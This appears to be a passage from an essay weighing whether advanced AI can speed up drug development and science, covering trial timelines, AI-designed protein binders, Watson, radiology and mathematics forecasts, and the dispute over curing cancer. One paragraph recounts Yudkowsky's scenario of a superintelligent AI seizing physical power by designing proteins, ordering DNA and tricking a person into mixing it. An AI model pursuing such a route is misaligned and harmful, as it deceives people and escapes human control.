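| 2023 | Phase 2a begins, looking for early signs of benefit in patients |
| November 2024 | The company announces the Phase 2a results |
| September 2026 | The first patient in Phase 3, the large trial meant to show whether the drug works, takes a dose |
| 2029 or 2030 | Regulators approve the drug, if things go well |

The last row is based on the lead investigator's estimate that approval will take three to four years. Choosing the target and the molecule took about 18 months. Conventional projects commonly take several years to get that far. The trials will take about eight years. If the AI had designed the drug instantly in 2019, the whole project would have been only about a seventh shorter.

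But much of those eight years is spent on things other than waiting for lungs to respond. Patients in the Phase 2a trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, and most of the rest of the trial was spent recruiting patients, running hospital sites and analysing data. Nearly two more years passed between the results and the first patient in Phase 3. A better reasoner might shorten this work by finding suitable patients faster or drafting documents for regulators.

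The Phase 2a results are promising but uncertain. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after treatment, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. With so few patients, chance could account for much of the difference, so a larger trial is necessary.

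### Do better candidates fail less often?

Drugs fail most often in Phase 2, when researchers first find out whether they help patients. According to the trade group BIO, from 2011 to 2020, 52% of drugs passed Phase 1, 29% of those passed Phase 2, 58% of those passed Phase 3, and regulators approved 91% of the drugs that passed all three, so about 8% of the drugs that entered Phase 1 were approved.

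*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that among drugs AI had helped to discover, 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase 1, far above the usual rate, and 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase 2. If those rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, the overall success rate would be about 18%, more than double the usual rate.

The Phase 1 result is hard to attribute to chance, but Phase 1 mostly shows that a drug is safe enough to continue. The Phase 2 result is very weak evidence that AI helped. If AI had made no difference and each drug had the usual 29% chance of passing, at least 4 out of 10 would still pass about one time in three. So far, AI seems to be better at designing molecules that people can tolerate than at choosing the right target, although many of these drugs date from well before today's reasoning models.

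The evidence is stronger that knowing more about a disease improves the odds of success. Minikel and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that drugs are 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market when human genetic evidence links their target to the disease. Companies can know whether such a link has been found before they spend anything on trials. But the evidence comes from measuring the DNA and health of huge numbers of people, so a reasoner can use it only for diseases where someone has made those measurements.

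Proposing more drug candidates is much less useful than picking better ones. In Scannell and Bosley's model (*When Quality Beats Quantity*, 2016), raising the correlation between laboratory results and a drug's effect in patients by 0.1 can help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. This helps explain Eroom's law, since the industry became far better at screening compounds while some of its laboratory models remained poor guides to human disease. An AI that finds a better cell model of Alzheimer's could therefore do more good than one that designs a million molecules to test in existing models.

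### Could a much better drug have a shorter trial?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect a benefit. A standard rule of thumb supports this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs roughly this many patients:

patients per group = 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. A trial of a weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a drug four times as effective needs 25.

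A trial can detect a strong effect sooner than a weak one. Suppose untreated Alzheimer's patients lose four points a year on a test of memory and thinking. A drug that slows the decline by a quarter puts treated patients 1.5 points ahead after 18 months. A drug that stops the decline gives them the same lead after four and a half months. The length of a trial therefore depends partly on how well the drug works, and better reasoning could lead to more effective drugs.

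Safety testing is harder to speed up. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, however well the drug works. If the harm takes five years to appear, researchers can't observe it until someone has taken the drug for five years. Regulators can approve a very effective drug earlier and watch for such harms afterwards, but patients then bear more of the risk.

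The COVID-19 vaccines show how fast testing can go. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Governments paid for factories before the results were in, and companies prepared later trials while earlier ones were still running. A trial of 30,000 people produced a clear answer within months because the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases and the virus was spreading widely. Testing and manufacturing still took nearly all of the 11 months, and few diseases spread so fast or attract so much money.

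Researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring an early sign of benefit, such as the amount of HIV in the blood, instead of waiting to see who falls ill or dies. A better reasoner might find such signs for other diseases. It would still need long-term results to know that a sign reliably predicts benefit, because a drug can improve a measurement without helping the patient.

### Choosing what to test

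Choosing the right experiment is more valuable when experiments are scarce. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's Co-Scientist, thinks the constraint is beginning to shift from running experiments to deciding which ones to run, according to R&D World.

Co-Scientist's best-known success came when it ranked Penadés's hypothesis first out of five. Google DeepMind says that the superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them as "keys" to get into new host species, and that knowing this at the start would have saved Penadés's team years. But Le Page (2025), in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, reports that the AI had access to a 2023 paper in which the team described how the genetic elements involved steal tails from viruses. The missing step was that these elements could also pick up tails outside their own cell. Penadés said that all the pieces had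 already been published and that the system put them together.

Combining published findings is still useful, especially if the experts who wrote the papers hadn't managed to do it. But this was a good test only of whether Co-Scientist can find an answer that is nearly in the literature.

Le Page also quotes Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, who criticized the liver-fibrosis result, in which Co-Scientist's choices did better than Peltz's. O'Reilly said that Co-Scientist's drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. If so, the AI found good candidates without discovering much. A reliable way to find overlooked candidates would still be useful to a doctor hoping to reuse an existing drug.

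Another system, Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* says that both systems took hours to do reading and analysis that normally takes a team weeks or months. Neither system's drugs have yet been shown to help patients, and most drug candidates fail that test.

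The best evidence that AI can choose experiments well comes from AI research. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

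At that efficiency, a laboratory would need less than half as many experiments to learn the same amount. But on LabBench, which tests real laboratory decisions, the same model met well under half of the criteria. Feedback probably explains part of the difference, because an experiment on a small AI model finishes quickly and gives a clear score. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy.

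AI may also steer scientists towards experiments that will probably work but teach them little. Gamble reports that nearly half of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, although many also saw their fields becoming more ambitious.

### What automated laboratories can and can't speed up

Automated laboratories aim to get experiments done faster by having robots run the ones an AI proposes. A robot running day and night operates 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a technician works. This can save a lot of time when each test is quick, as when GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks' robots tried 36,000 mixtures for making a protein.

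Few kinds of experiment are that easy to automate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that existing automated laboratories can mostly do some chemistry experiments, and that anything involving animals is much harder. The laboratories are also very expensive. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of them, about a tenth of what one drug's trials cost by Teslo's figure of more than a billion dollars.

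An AI that runs lab equipment may be less adaptable than its test scores suggest. According to *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), good results on microscope benchmarks don't necessarily carry over to new tasks. By contrast, a human technician who has learned to use a microscope can usually cope with an unfamiliar sample, or at least notice that something looks wrong.

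More robots can run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten the time that cells or organisms take to grow. A human cell line that divides once a day takes 20 days to get from one cell to a million. An AI could save some of that time by starting with more cells or by finding an experiment that needs fewer. But directly observing whether a treatment still works after five years takes five years.

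## Can a general AI acquire the skills and tools it lacks?

A general AI can acquire many of the skills and tools it lacks, as long as somebody already has the knowledge or can collect the data. Acquiring them makes it more likely to solve a given problem but doesn't guarantee success.

People acquire skills this way too. Francis Crick trained as a physicist, moved into biology in his thirties, and in 1953 worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, using X-ray measurements that other scientists had made. His ignorance of biology at 30 would have been a poor reason to expect him to fail in the field, and a model's low score on a biology benchmark may be an equally poor reason to think it can't master the subject.

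### The argument from acquired competence

The best argument for the guarantee relies on what a general reasoner could become:

1. It can notice what it lacks for a given problem.
2. It can learn whatever people already know about the field.
3. It can call a specialised model, or build one if none exists.
4. It can commission experiments to supply missing data and test its answers.
5. A reasoner that does all this becomes competent at the problem and solves it.

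This argument takes as given that AI's abilities are uneven and that science needs data. A critic who shows that a model can't predict protein shapes has only identified an ability the model would have to get from another tool, such as AlphaFold.

The steps all have to work. If each of the first four works 90% of the time, all four work only about 66% of the time. A reasoner can try again after a failure, but only if it notices the failure, so a lot depends on the first step.

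### Claude designs proteins

Anthropic tested parts of this argument in an experiment it published in August 2026. Claude designed binders, which are proteins that latch onto a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target. Designing a new binder has historically taken specialists weeks or months per target, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026).

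In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two versions of Claude designed protein binders for 16 targets, including a protein from the Nipah virus, the gene-editing enzyme Cas9 and several proteins involved in cancer or inflammation. Claude delivered 30 designs for each target, and two outside laboratories made and tested them. One target clumped together during testing, which left 15 with usable results.

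| Set-up | Designs that bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 88 of 390 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 104 of 390 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, a separate 24-hour session for each target | 158 of 450 | 35.1% |

Including a few extra sessions, 354 of Claude's 1,320 designs (27%) bound to their targets, and Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic puts the typical hit rate at 10–15%. On RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 entries in an open competition.

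These comparisons favour Claude but are imperfect. Claude's reading list included reports on that competition, most of the targets were already well studied, and Anthropic didn't give human experts the same tools and budget. A binder is only the first step towards a drug, and nobody tested whether these binders do anything useful in a cell.

People chose the targets, paid for the computing and ordered the laboratory tests. While Claude worked, they approved requests for access and restarted crashed sessions. Claude chose the binding site on each protein, installed the software, produced the designs and ranked them.

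Claude did all this with a prompt of about 16,000 words. Roughly a third was scientific guidance, including which tools to consider and how to score designs. The rest covered topics like budgeting, supervising sub-agents and checking results, and Anthropic had revised those parts over test runs until Claude could reliably work for a day or two. The experiment is good evidence that Claude can learn from written material and call specialised models, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude can notice what it lacks, because experts had already worked out most of what it would need.

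The failures are a reason to doubt that it would always notice. None of Claude's 90 designs bound to MBP, a bacterial protein, even though a known binder worked in the same test. The software Claude used to score its designs gave little warning. Median scores were 0.68 to 0.70 for the three least successful targets and 0.72 for each of two targets that went well. The problem showed up only in the laboratory results, which Claude had no chance to use in a second round.

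The more capable model didn't always do better, either. Twelve of the 90 designs from Opus 4.8 sessions bound to TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation and that the drug Humira blocks. None of the 60 designs from Mythos Preview, the stronger model overall, bound to it. Chance may explain this, since each session ran only once, and the models also used different design tools. Still, Anthropic finds it unsurprising that a generally less capable model would sometimes do better at a task this complex.

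### Whose competence is it?

Claude used specialised programs to design the proteins. Ten of them generated structures that ended up in the tested designs, and three others predicted how well each design would bind. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, describes the approach as three layers: a generalist model that plans, specialist models that design and predict, and an automated laboratory that measures.

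Claude added nothing measurable to the specialised models at one task, judging which designs would bind. Shanehsazzadeh scored Claude's rankings by average precision, which is higher when the designs that bind are near the top of the list. Claude scored 0.48 and the prediction software alone scored 0.52, while a random order would have scored about 0.35.

Another automated workflow, built around one of the same design programs, produced ten designs for a target called TREM2, and nine of them bound. Claude's ten top-ranked designs from each of its three sessions did about as well, with 10, 9 and 10 binding. Much of Claude's success on that target may therefore come from the specialised programs. But TREM2 was Claude's easiest target, and there is no such comparison for the harder ones.

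It is fairest to credit the whole system, Claude and its tools together, with competence at designing binders for well-studied proteins. Someone who needs a binder has little reason to care which part deserves the credit, but the dependence on tools affects whether broad reasoning ability guarantees success, because such a system may fail at a problem for which no good tools exist. For example, specialised models of how cells respond to genetic changes often do no better than simple averages, so Claude would have no tool for that task comparable to those it uses for binder design.

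A general AI that lacks a tool can write and train a new model, and automating AI research should make it much better at this. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence to arrive in every domain soon afterwards. One reason to agree is that specialised models learn from measurements, which better AI research can't supply.

### Are general models better at science than scientific ones?

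In *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models did better than models with extra scientific training. The study tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental evidence in chemistry, biology and materials science, for example, what a microscope image or a chemical spectrum shows.

The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. The best specialised model scored 29.0%, while Gemini 4 Argon, a general model from Google, had the top score of 54.9%. This suggests that scientific training is no substitute for a strong general model. It doesn't show that scientific training does harm, because the models also differed in size and training, and all four specialised models came from the same family, Intern.

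These four are still language models that can discuss many sciences, unlike predictors built for one task, such as AlphaFold or ESMFold2 (one of the programs that scored Claude's designs). Narrow predictors still have the advantage when there is a lot of data and the task is always the same. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, used ESMFold2 and related models to build an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted protein structures. Asking a chatbot to reason about a billion proteins one at a time would be far too expensive, even if it were as accurate.

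Han and colleagues also tested whether models notice missing evidence by asking the questions again without their images. The models pointed out that they lacked visual evidence and declined to give a definite answer in only 9.2% of 31,248 attempts. The prompt did ask for an answer, and the text sometimes contained enough clues to guess. But accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 percentage points without the images, so the models often failed to point out that they lacked evidence they needed.

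Giving models tools helped a little. When eleven models could search the web, and most could also run code, the best score rose from 54.9% to 56.1%. Han and colleagues attributed 708 corrected answers to the tools, but also 250 answers that changed from right to wrong. Some models chose the wrong tool or trusted a search result over the experiment they were given.

Models can sometimes notice gaps. In a second experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 analysed raw measurements of a chemical sample. It flagged four signals it couldn't confidently identify and proposed adding heavy water to find out what they were. The laboratory had independently run the same check. However, this is a standard technique, and a missing routine test is much easier to notice than something a whole field has overlooked.

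Current evidence best supports the argument's premises that an AI can learn what people have written down and use existing specialised models. It can also propose useful experiments, at least routine ones. The evidence that it can reliably notice what it lacks is weaker, and the evidence that it can build a good specialised model where data are scarce is weaker still.

### Many services instead of one mind

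The general reasoner in the argument doesn't have to be a single model. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that advanced AI could take the form of many systems that each provide a service, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as one that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services".)

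One of the services would develop new ones. If no system can predict how a drug affects the liver, this service would collect data, train a model and add it to the collection. The collection would then have general intelligence even if no single service did. The services could also pool experience, as when every self-driving car benefits from one car's mistake.

Drexler distinguishes learning from competence and points out that either can exist without the other. A newborn can learn almost any profession but can't practise one, while a finished translation program may translate well even though it can't learn anything more. Definitions of superintelligence often don't separate the two, which makes it easy to assume that a system able to learn chemistry can already do it.

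Developers have since relied on broad models more than this picture suggests. They usually adapt one large language model to many tasks instead of training a separate system for each. But Claude's protein work resembles Drexler's picture, with a broad model coordinating narrow ones. He returns to the idea in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, where he argues that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

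This is a good reply to the view that AI can't solve a wide range of problems unless one model excels at everything. But it doesn't guarantee success on X, because a service that develops new services may fail to develop the one X needs. Drexler calls the services "asymptotically" comprehensive, meaning that they get ever closer to covering every task, so a particular task could still remain out of reach for a very long time.

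### Does frontier science require belonging to a community?

Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied how laboratories copied a new laser, thinks language models (LLMs) can't learn everything they need by reading. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he argues that scientists make discoveries as members of a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems. He says an AI that isn't part of such a community can never make a genuine scientific discovery.

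Collins gives the example of BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON received data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide what to look for and which observations to trust. Collins thinks computers excel once people have agreed on the rules and the data, as in chess, but that scientists at the frontier are still arguing about both.

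In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) report that Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. The paper had equations, clear figures and a professor's name on it, but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. Collins and Thorne attribute the physicists' judgement largely to unwritten knowledge that experts pick up in conversation, which isn't available to an AI trained on text.

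In a survey reported in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The models did worst in fields where several approaches compete and theories keep changing. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment has no effect, whereas human scientists did so more freely. These are weaknesses of current models and don't show that an AI could never overcome them.

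The best reply to Collins is that an AI could join scientists' conversations. Collins and Thorne write only that language models "cannot or do not currently access such discourse". A laboratory could record its meetings, let an AI agent ask questions and give it the results of each experiment. Much of the physicists' judgement also relied on things an AI could look up. Five of the eight reasons Collins lists for ignoring the paper are about the journal or the author's reputation and record.

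Collins and Thorne also argue that language models often seem to reason better because people have written more for them to learn from. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of a famous game-show puzzle, and about a year later language models could solve it. They could have copied that solution, but AI has also proved conjectures that nobody had proved before, and it couldn't have copied those proofs. Collins could accept them, since he thinks computers can solve mathematical problems and make discoveries where the rules are fixed.

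He makes a similar concession about molecular biology, which he calls "hypernormal" science. Its researchers agree so thoroughly on methods and assumptions that they make progress mostly by solving large numbers of well-defined puzzles, so machines can contribute. If he is right, his objection doesn't apply to much of drug design. It is more persuasive about the causes of Alzheimer's, because researchers still disagree about what goes wrong in the brain and which measurements matter most.

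### Knowledge that took generations

A related objection is that people solve problems mainly with knowledge that earlier generations left them. *Limits to Learning*, which draws on Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, points to Arctic explorers who starved in places where the Inuit had lived for centuries. The explorers were probably no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make the right clothes, and they couldn't work it out in time.

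The essay makes the same argument about the moon landings. Engineers succeeded after centuries of physics and many failed rockets, and astronauts trained in simulators. It concludes that a superintelligence would also have to collect data by trial and error before it could do anything unprecedented. A program can master Go in days because it can generate as many practice games as it likes, but most real-world tasks can't be practised that way.

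*Limits to Learning* goes too far in claiming that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none". Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra. The essay attributes the gap to a human instinct for imitation, but such an instinct is itself a difference between individual brains, and a very important one for learning.

A better reply is that accumulated knowledge is essential, but AI has unusually good access to it. A language model is trained on a huge share of what people have written. AI systems could also accumulate their own knowledge much faster than people do, because one system can share a discovery with all the others at once, while each human generation has to spend about 20 years educating the next.

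The explorers' story can also support this reply. Roald Amundsen spent two winters learning from the Inuit before he led the first expedition to reach the South Pole, where he used their style of fur clothing. A capable newcomer can learn quickly from people who already know what to do. For an unsolved problem, nobody has that knowledge yet, so the newcomer also has to do the experiments.

### What "could acquire" adds

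An AI has a skill if it succeeds now, with the tools and time available, and could acquire the skill if it would succeed after some further learning, building and testing. The second claim is often more reasonable because it doesn't treat today's weaknesses as permanent. But it is very hard to refute without a limit on that further work, since a defender can answer any failure by saying that the AI needed more time.

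More resources don't always help. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, its computing budget per target was 2.8 times what it was when it worked on all of them together. On the 13 targets common to both set-ups, it produced 143 binders working on one target at a time, about 38% more than the 104 it produced working on them together. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the larger budget and how much from concentrating on one target. Even with the extra money and focus, it produced no binders for MBP.

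How quickly a system can acquire a skill also depends on the data others have already collected. Claude produced its binders in sessions of two days or less, plus weeks of laboratory testing. However, its specialised tools relied on protein structures that took other scientists half a century to collect. An AI might need far less data to master another part of biology, but someone would still have to collect it.

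A useful claim would state a budget and a deadline, for example that by 2040 an AI with $1 billion and access to ordinary laboratories will find a drug that halves the rate of decline in Alzheimer's. That claim could be true, and people could check it.

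## How have forecasts about particular scientific problems turned out?

Forecasts that used AI's general progress to predict how it would do on a particular problem have been badly wrong in both directions. Forecasters in the 2010s expected too much of AI in medicine, and AI researchers in 2023 expected far too little of it in mathematics. One of the earliest forecasts, about proteins, was partly right.

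### Protein folding

In 2008 Yudkowsky, who wrote the story about the alien message, published the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. It describes how an AI much smarter than people might gain power over the physical world. The AI would first "crack the protein folding problem" well enough to write DNA sequences whose proteins fill chosen roles in a complex chemical system. It would then email the sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and trick someone into mixing the vials the laboratories sent back.

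Yudkowsky argued in very general terms that people judge intelligence by the gap between a dull person and Einstein, but that the gap between a mouse and a person is a better guide to what a superintelligence could do. By his own account in 2022, critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without "planet-sized supercomputers". The doubt was reasonable at the time, because computer scientists had proved simplified versions of the problem NP-hard.

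AlphaFold 2 settled much of the argument about predicting protein shapes in 2020. Google DeepMind trained it with roughly the computing power of 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks, so critics who said the problem would require supercomputers were wrong. If a program trained with that little computing power can predict the shapes of most natural proteins, a superintelligence with the same data surely could too.

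The scenario did not suggest, though, that a narrow program with no general reasoning ability would solve the problem first, or that it would need to learn from structures measured over decades.

Yudkowsky's original claim also involved a harder task than predicting protein shapes. His AI has to design new proteins that work together, and get them right without testing them first. Designers have made some progress. For example, 27% of the proteins Claude designed bound to their targets. Designing an enzyme to order is still difficult, and appears on a list of grand challenges for biology published in September 2026.

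### Watson and cancer care

In February 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon turned to medicine. *IBM's Watson versus cancer* (Gorski, 2017) reports that the company announced Watson would revolutionise cancer treatment by distilling patients' data, experts' advice and thousands of new studies a year into recommendations. In October 2013 IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston said the hospital was using Watson for "its mission to eradicate cancer".

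Watson's quiz win gave some reason to think it could help cancer doctors. It had won by searching a huge amount of text and weighing the evidence for each possible answer, and cancer doctors have far more to read than they can manage. But a quiz question is a sentence or two long and has one agreed answer, while a cancer patient's record runs to many pages of abbreviations and test results, and often no published study fits the patient. Watson's advice therefore relied heavily on training by doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering.

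MD Anderson spent $62 million on its Watson project and shelved it in 2016 without using it to treat patients. The university's auditors criticised how the hospital had managed the project but said they were not judging the technology. Gorski describes a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, which found that Watson had fallen far short of IBM's promises. A year later STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, apparently for invented patients. IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business in 2022.

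Watson did better in some tests. At a hospital in Bengaluru, its advice matched a panel of doctors' in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But this also means that the doctors would usually have chosen the same treatment without it.

Even a perfect Watson couldn't have eradicated cancer, because it only chose among existing treatments. Its failure is weak evidence about today's AI, which reads papers and records far better. IBM may have been a decade early in expecting AI to read them well. But IBM was wrong to treat Watson's quiz victory as a sign that the system was nearly ready for hospitals.

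### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made a more precise forecast at a conference in Toronto in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He said it was "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better", then added that it might take ten. He reasoned that a program could learn from more scans than any radiologist sees in a career.

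Both deadlines have passed. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay had risen 48% in ten years. By then, regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for the field. Many did well on test images but were less accurate on scans from other hospitals.

Hinton also assumed too quickly that a program that could do one task could replace the whole job. In a study Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. By the formula for bottlenecks, a program that did all the interpretation instantly would let a radiologist do at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 1.56, times as much work. Hospitals could use that extra capacity if the number of scans kept growing.

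In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. There is good evidence that he was right about the direction. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and cut the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial doesn't show that the program would do better alone. His advice about training can't be defended in the same way. If medical schools had followed it, hospitals would now be short of thousands more radiologists.

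### Mathematics came decades early

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. The researchers' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving such a problem by about 2050.

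By mid-September 2026, an OpenAI model had presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the flow of fluids. Bischoff's *Which million-dollar math problem could AI solve next?* describes mathematicians speculating about what would come next. About two months later, in November, the Riemann hypothesis was resolved. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls it the "most classical and compelling" of the seven prize problems.

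Survey respondents also forecast that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for today's top mathematics journals. In a similar 2016 survey, the forecast was 43 years, but that question also required the AI to think of the theorems itself. People still choose most of the problems that AI solves, so that part of the 2016 forecast may not have failed yet.

A forecast of 50% by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026, so a single early proof wouldn't show that the researchers were badly mistaken. But AI solved dozens of famous problems in 2026, which is much harder to explain by luck. The survey didn't record why the researchers chose these dates, but one likely reason for the error is that the first widely available reasoning models, which were trained on problems with checkable answers, came out only in 2024.

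The mathematician Terence Tao was also too cautious. In November 2024 he looked at some of the hardest questions in FrontierMath, a new benchmark on which the best models scored under 2%, and said they would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". He thought solving them would take an expert in the field, or perhaps a graduate student working with an AI and algebra software. Six weeks later OpenAI announced a model that scored about 25%. It succeeded mostly on easier questions than the ones Tao had seen, so the result didn't contradict his forecast. But within two years, leading models had overtaken human experts on the benchmark.

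Someone who had learned from Watson and the radiologists to distrust every bold claim about AI would have missed all of this.

### The dispute over cancer

Amodei told investors in November 2026 that cancer and three other diseases "will be relics of the past" in less than a decade, which puts the deadline for his forecast in 2036. The founders made a much weaker claim in their letter. According to Constantin, they wrote only that AI could bring cures "within reach".

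Finding a cure doesn't necessarily end a disease. Since 2013, doctors have had pills that cure hepatitis C in about three months for more than 95% of the people who take them. The disease still killed about 240,000 people in 2022, because many infected people don't know they have it or can't get the pills. If an AI discovered a cure for a cancer, that cancer could likewise remain common for decades.

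Amodei's 2024 essay was more careful than the video. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay's timeline began only once powerful AI had arrived, and that it set different goals for the four diseases. For cancer, Amodei wrote that reductions of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases seemed possible, but that some rare, difficult cancers might well persist.

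Even the essay's goal of a 95% cut in cancer deaths is very ambitious. Cancer killed about 9.7 million people worldwide in 2022, and a 95% cut from that level would still leave almost half a million deaths a year. According to the essay, cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. To achieve it in ten years, death rates would have to fall by about 26% every year.

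Many doctors and drug developers agreed with Lauterbach, the former German health minister, that the ten-year deadline was impossible. Marcus (2026) collected their posts in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Marcus is a fierce critic of the AI industry, but some of the people he quotes are enthusiastic about AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol, for example, called the goal "unattainable" while describing himself as very optimistic about AI's effect on health. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* reports that Topol considers himself a "superfan" of Demis Hassabis, who has made a similar forecast.

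Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought Amodei's outcome "not likely" because biologists have mapped very little of their subject and randomised trials in people take a long time. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company that develops cancer drugs, pointed out that a drug entering trials today would reach patients in the 2030s. He considered it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease, as HIV now is for many people, which would be a wonderful result but would still leave a great many people with cancer.

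Eliminating cancer would probably require preventing it, and prevention is especially slow to test because researchers have to give a treatment to healthy people and wait to see who falls ill. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* observes that people can take a lifetime to get sick, and argues that no amount of intelligence can get around this. Better screening will probably come sooner, though Demsas (2026) notes that not everyone means this by "curing cancer".

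One of the most detailed replies came from Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board. According to קאהאן (2026), in *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות* ("Drug giant's chief cools the enthusiasm"), he told the *Financial Times* that we understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. He argued that AI models learn and predict much better in code and language because we understand a much larger share of them.

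The 5% is an impression, since nobody can measure how much remains unknown. Another critic quoted by Marcus put the share of biology for which data exist at under 1%. Narasimhan's forecasts about drug development are easier to check:

- AI can already cut up to two years from early drug discovery, which takes four years on average.
- Within a decade, AI could cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to eight.
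- He hopes that the share of drugs entering human trials that succeed will rise from 8% to 12%.

These numbers are less discouraging than the headlines about them. If failures took as long as successes, the same amount of work would produce 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as many new drugs. But the improvement would come too late for Amodei's deadline, because a drug begun in 2036 wouldn't reach patients until about 2044.

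Narasimhan disagrees with the AI companies mainly about how long it will take to fill the gaps in biologists' knowledge. 赵 (2026) reports in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* ("Novartis CEO questions AI industry's cancer forecasts") that he thinks regulators might relax their requirements if researchers could show that they can reliably predict a drug's effects in people. For now, he says, drugs still have to be tested in animals and then in people. He expects the truth to lie somewhere between the AI companies' hopes and the drug industry's doubts.

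His seat on Anthropic's board gives him a reason to support the company's forecast, so his doubts are more credible. But Anthropic is buying small biotechnology companies and building its own laboratories, so it may come to compete with Novartis.

The participants are therefore arguing about at least four different outcomes:

| Outcome | Who has described it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
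| Drugs take eight years to develop instead of 12 | Narasimhan | Development times of newly approved drugs |
| Advanced cancer becomes a chronic disease | Kirchuk | How long patients with advanced cancer live |
| Cancer deaths and new cases fall by 95% | Amodei's 2024 essay | National death and cancer registers |
| Cancer is a relic of the past | Amodei's 2026 video | Almost nobody getting cancer |

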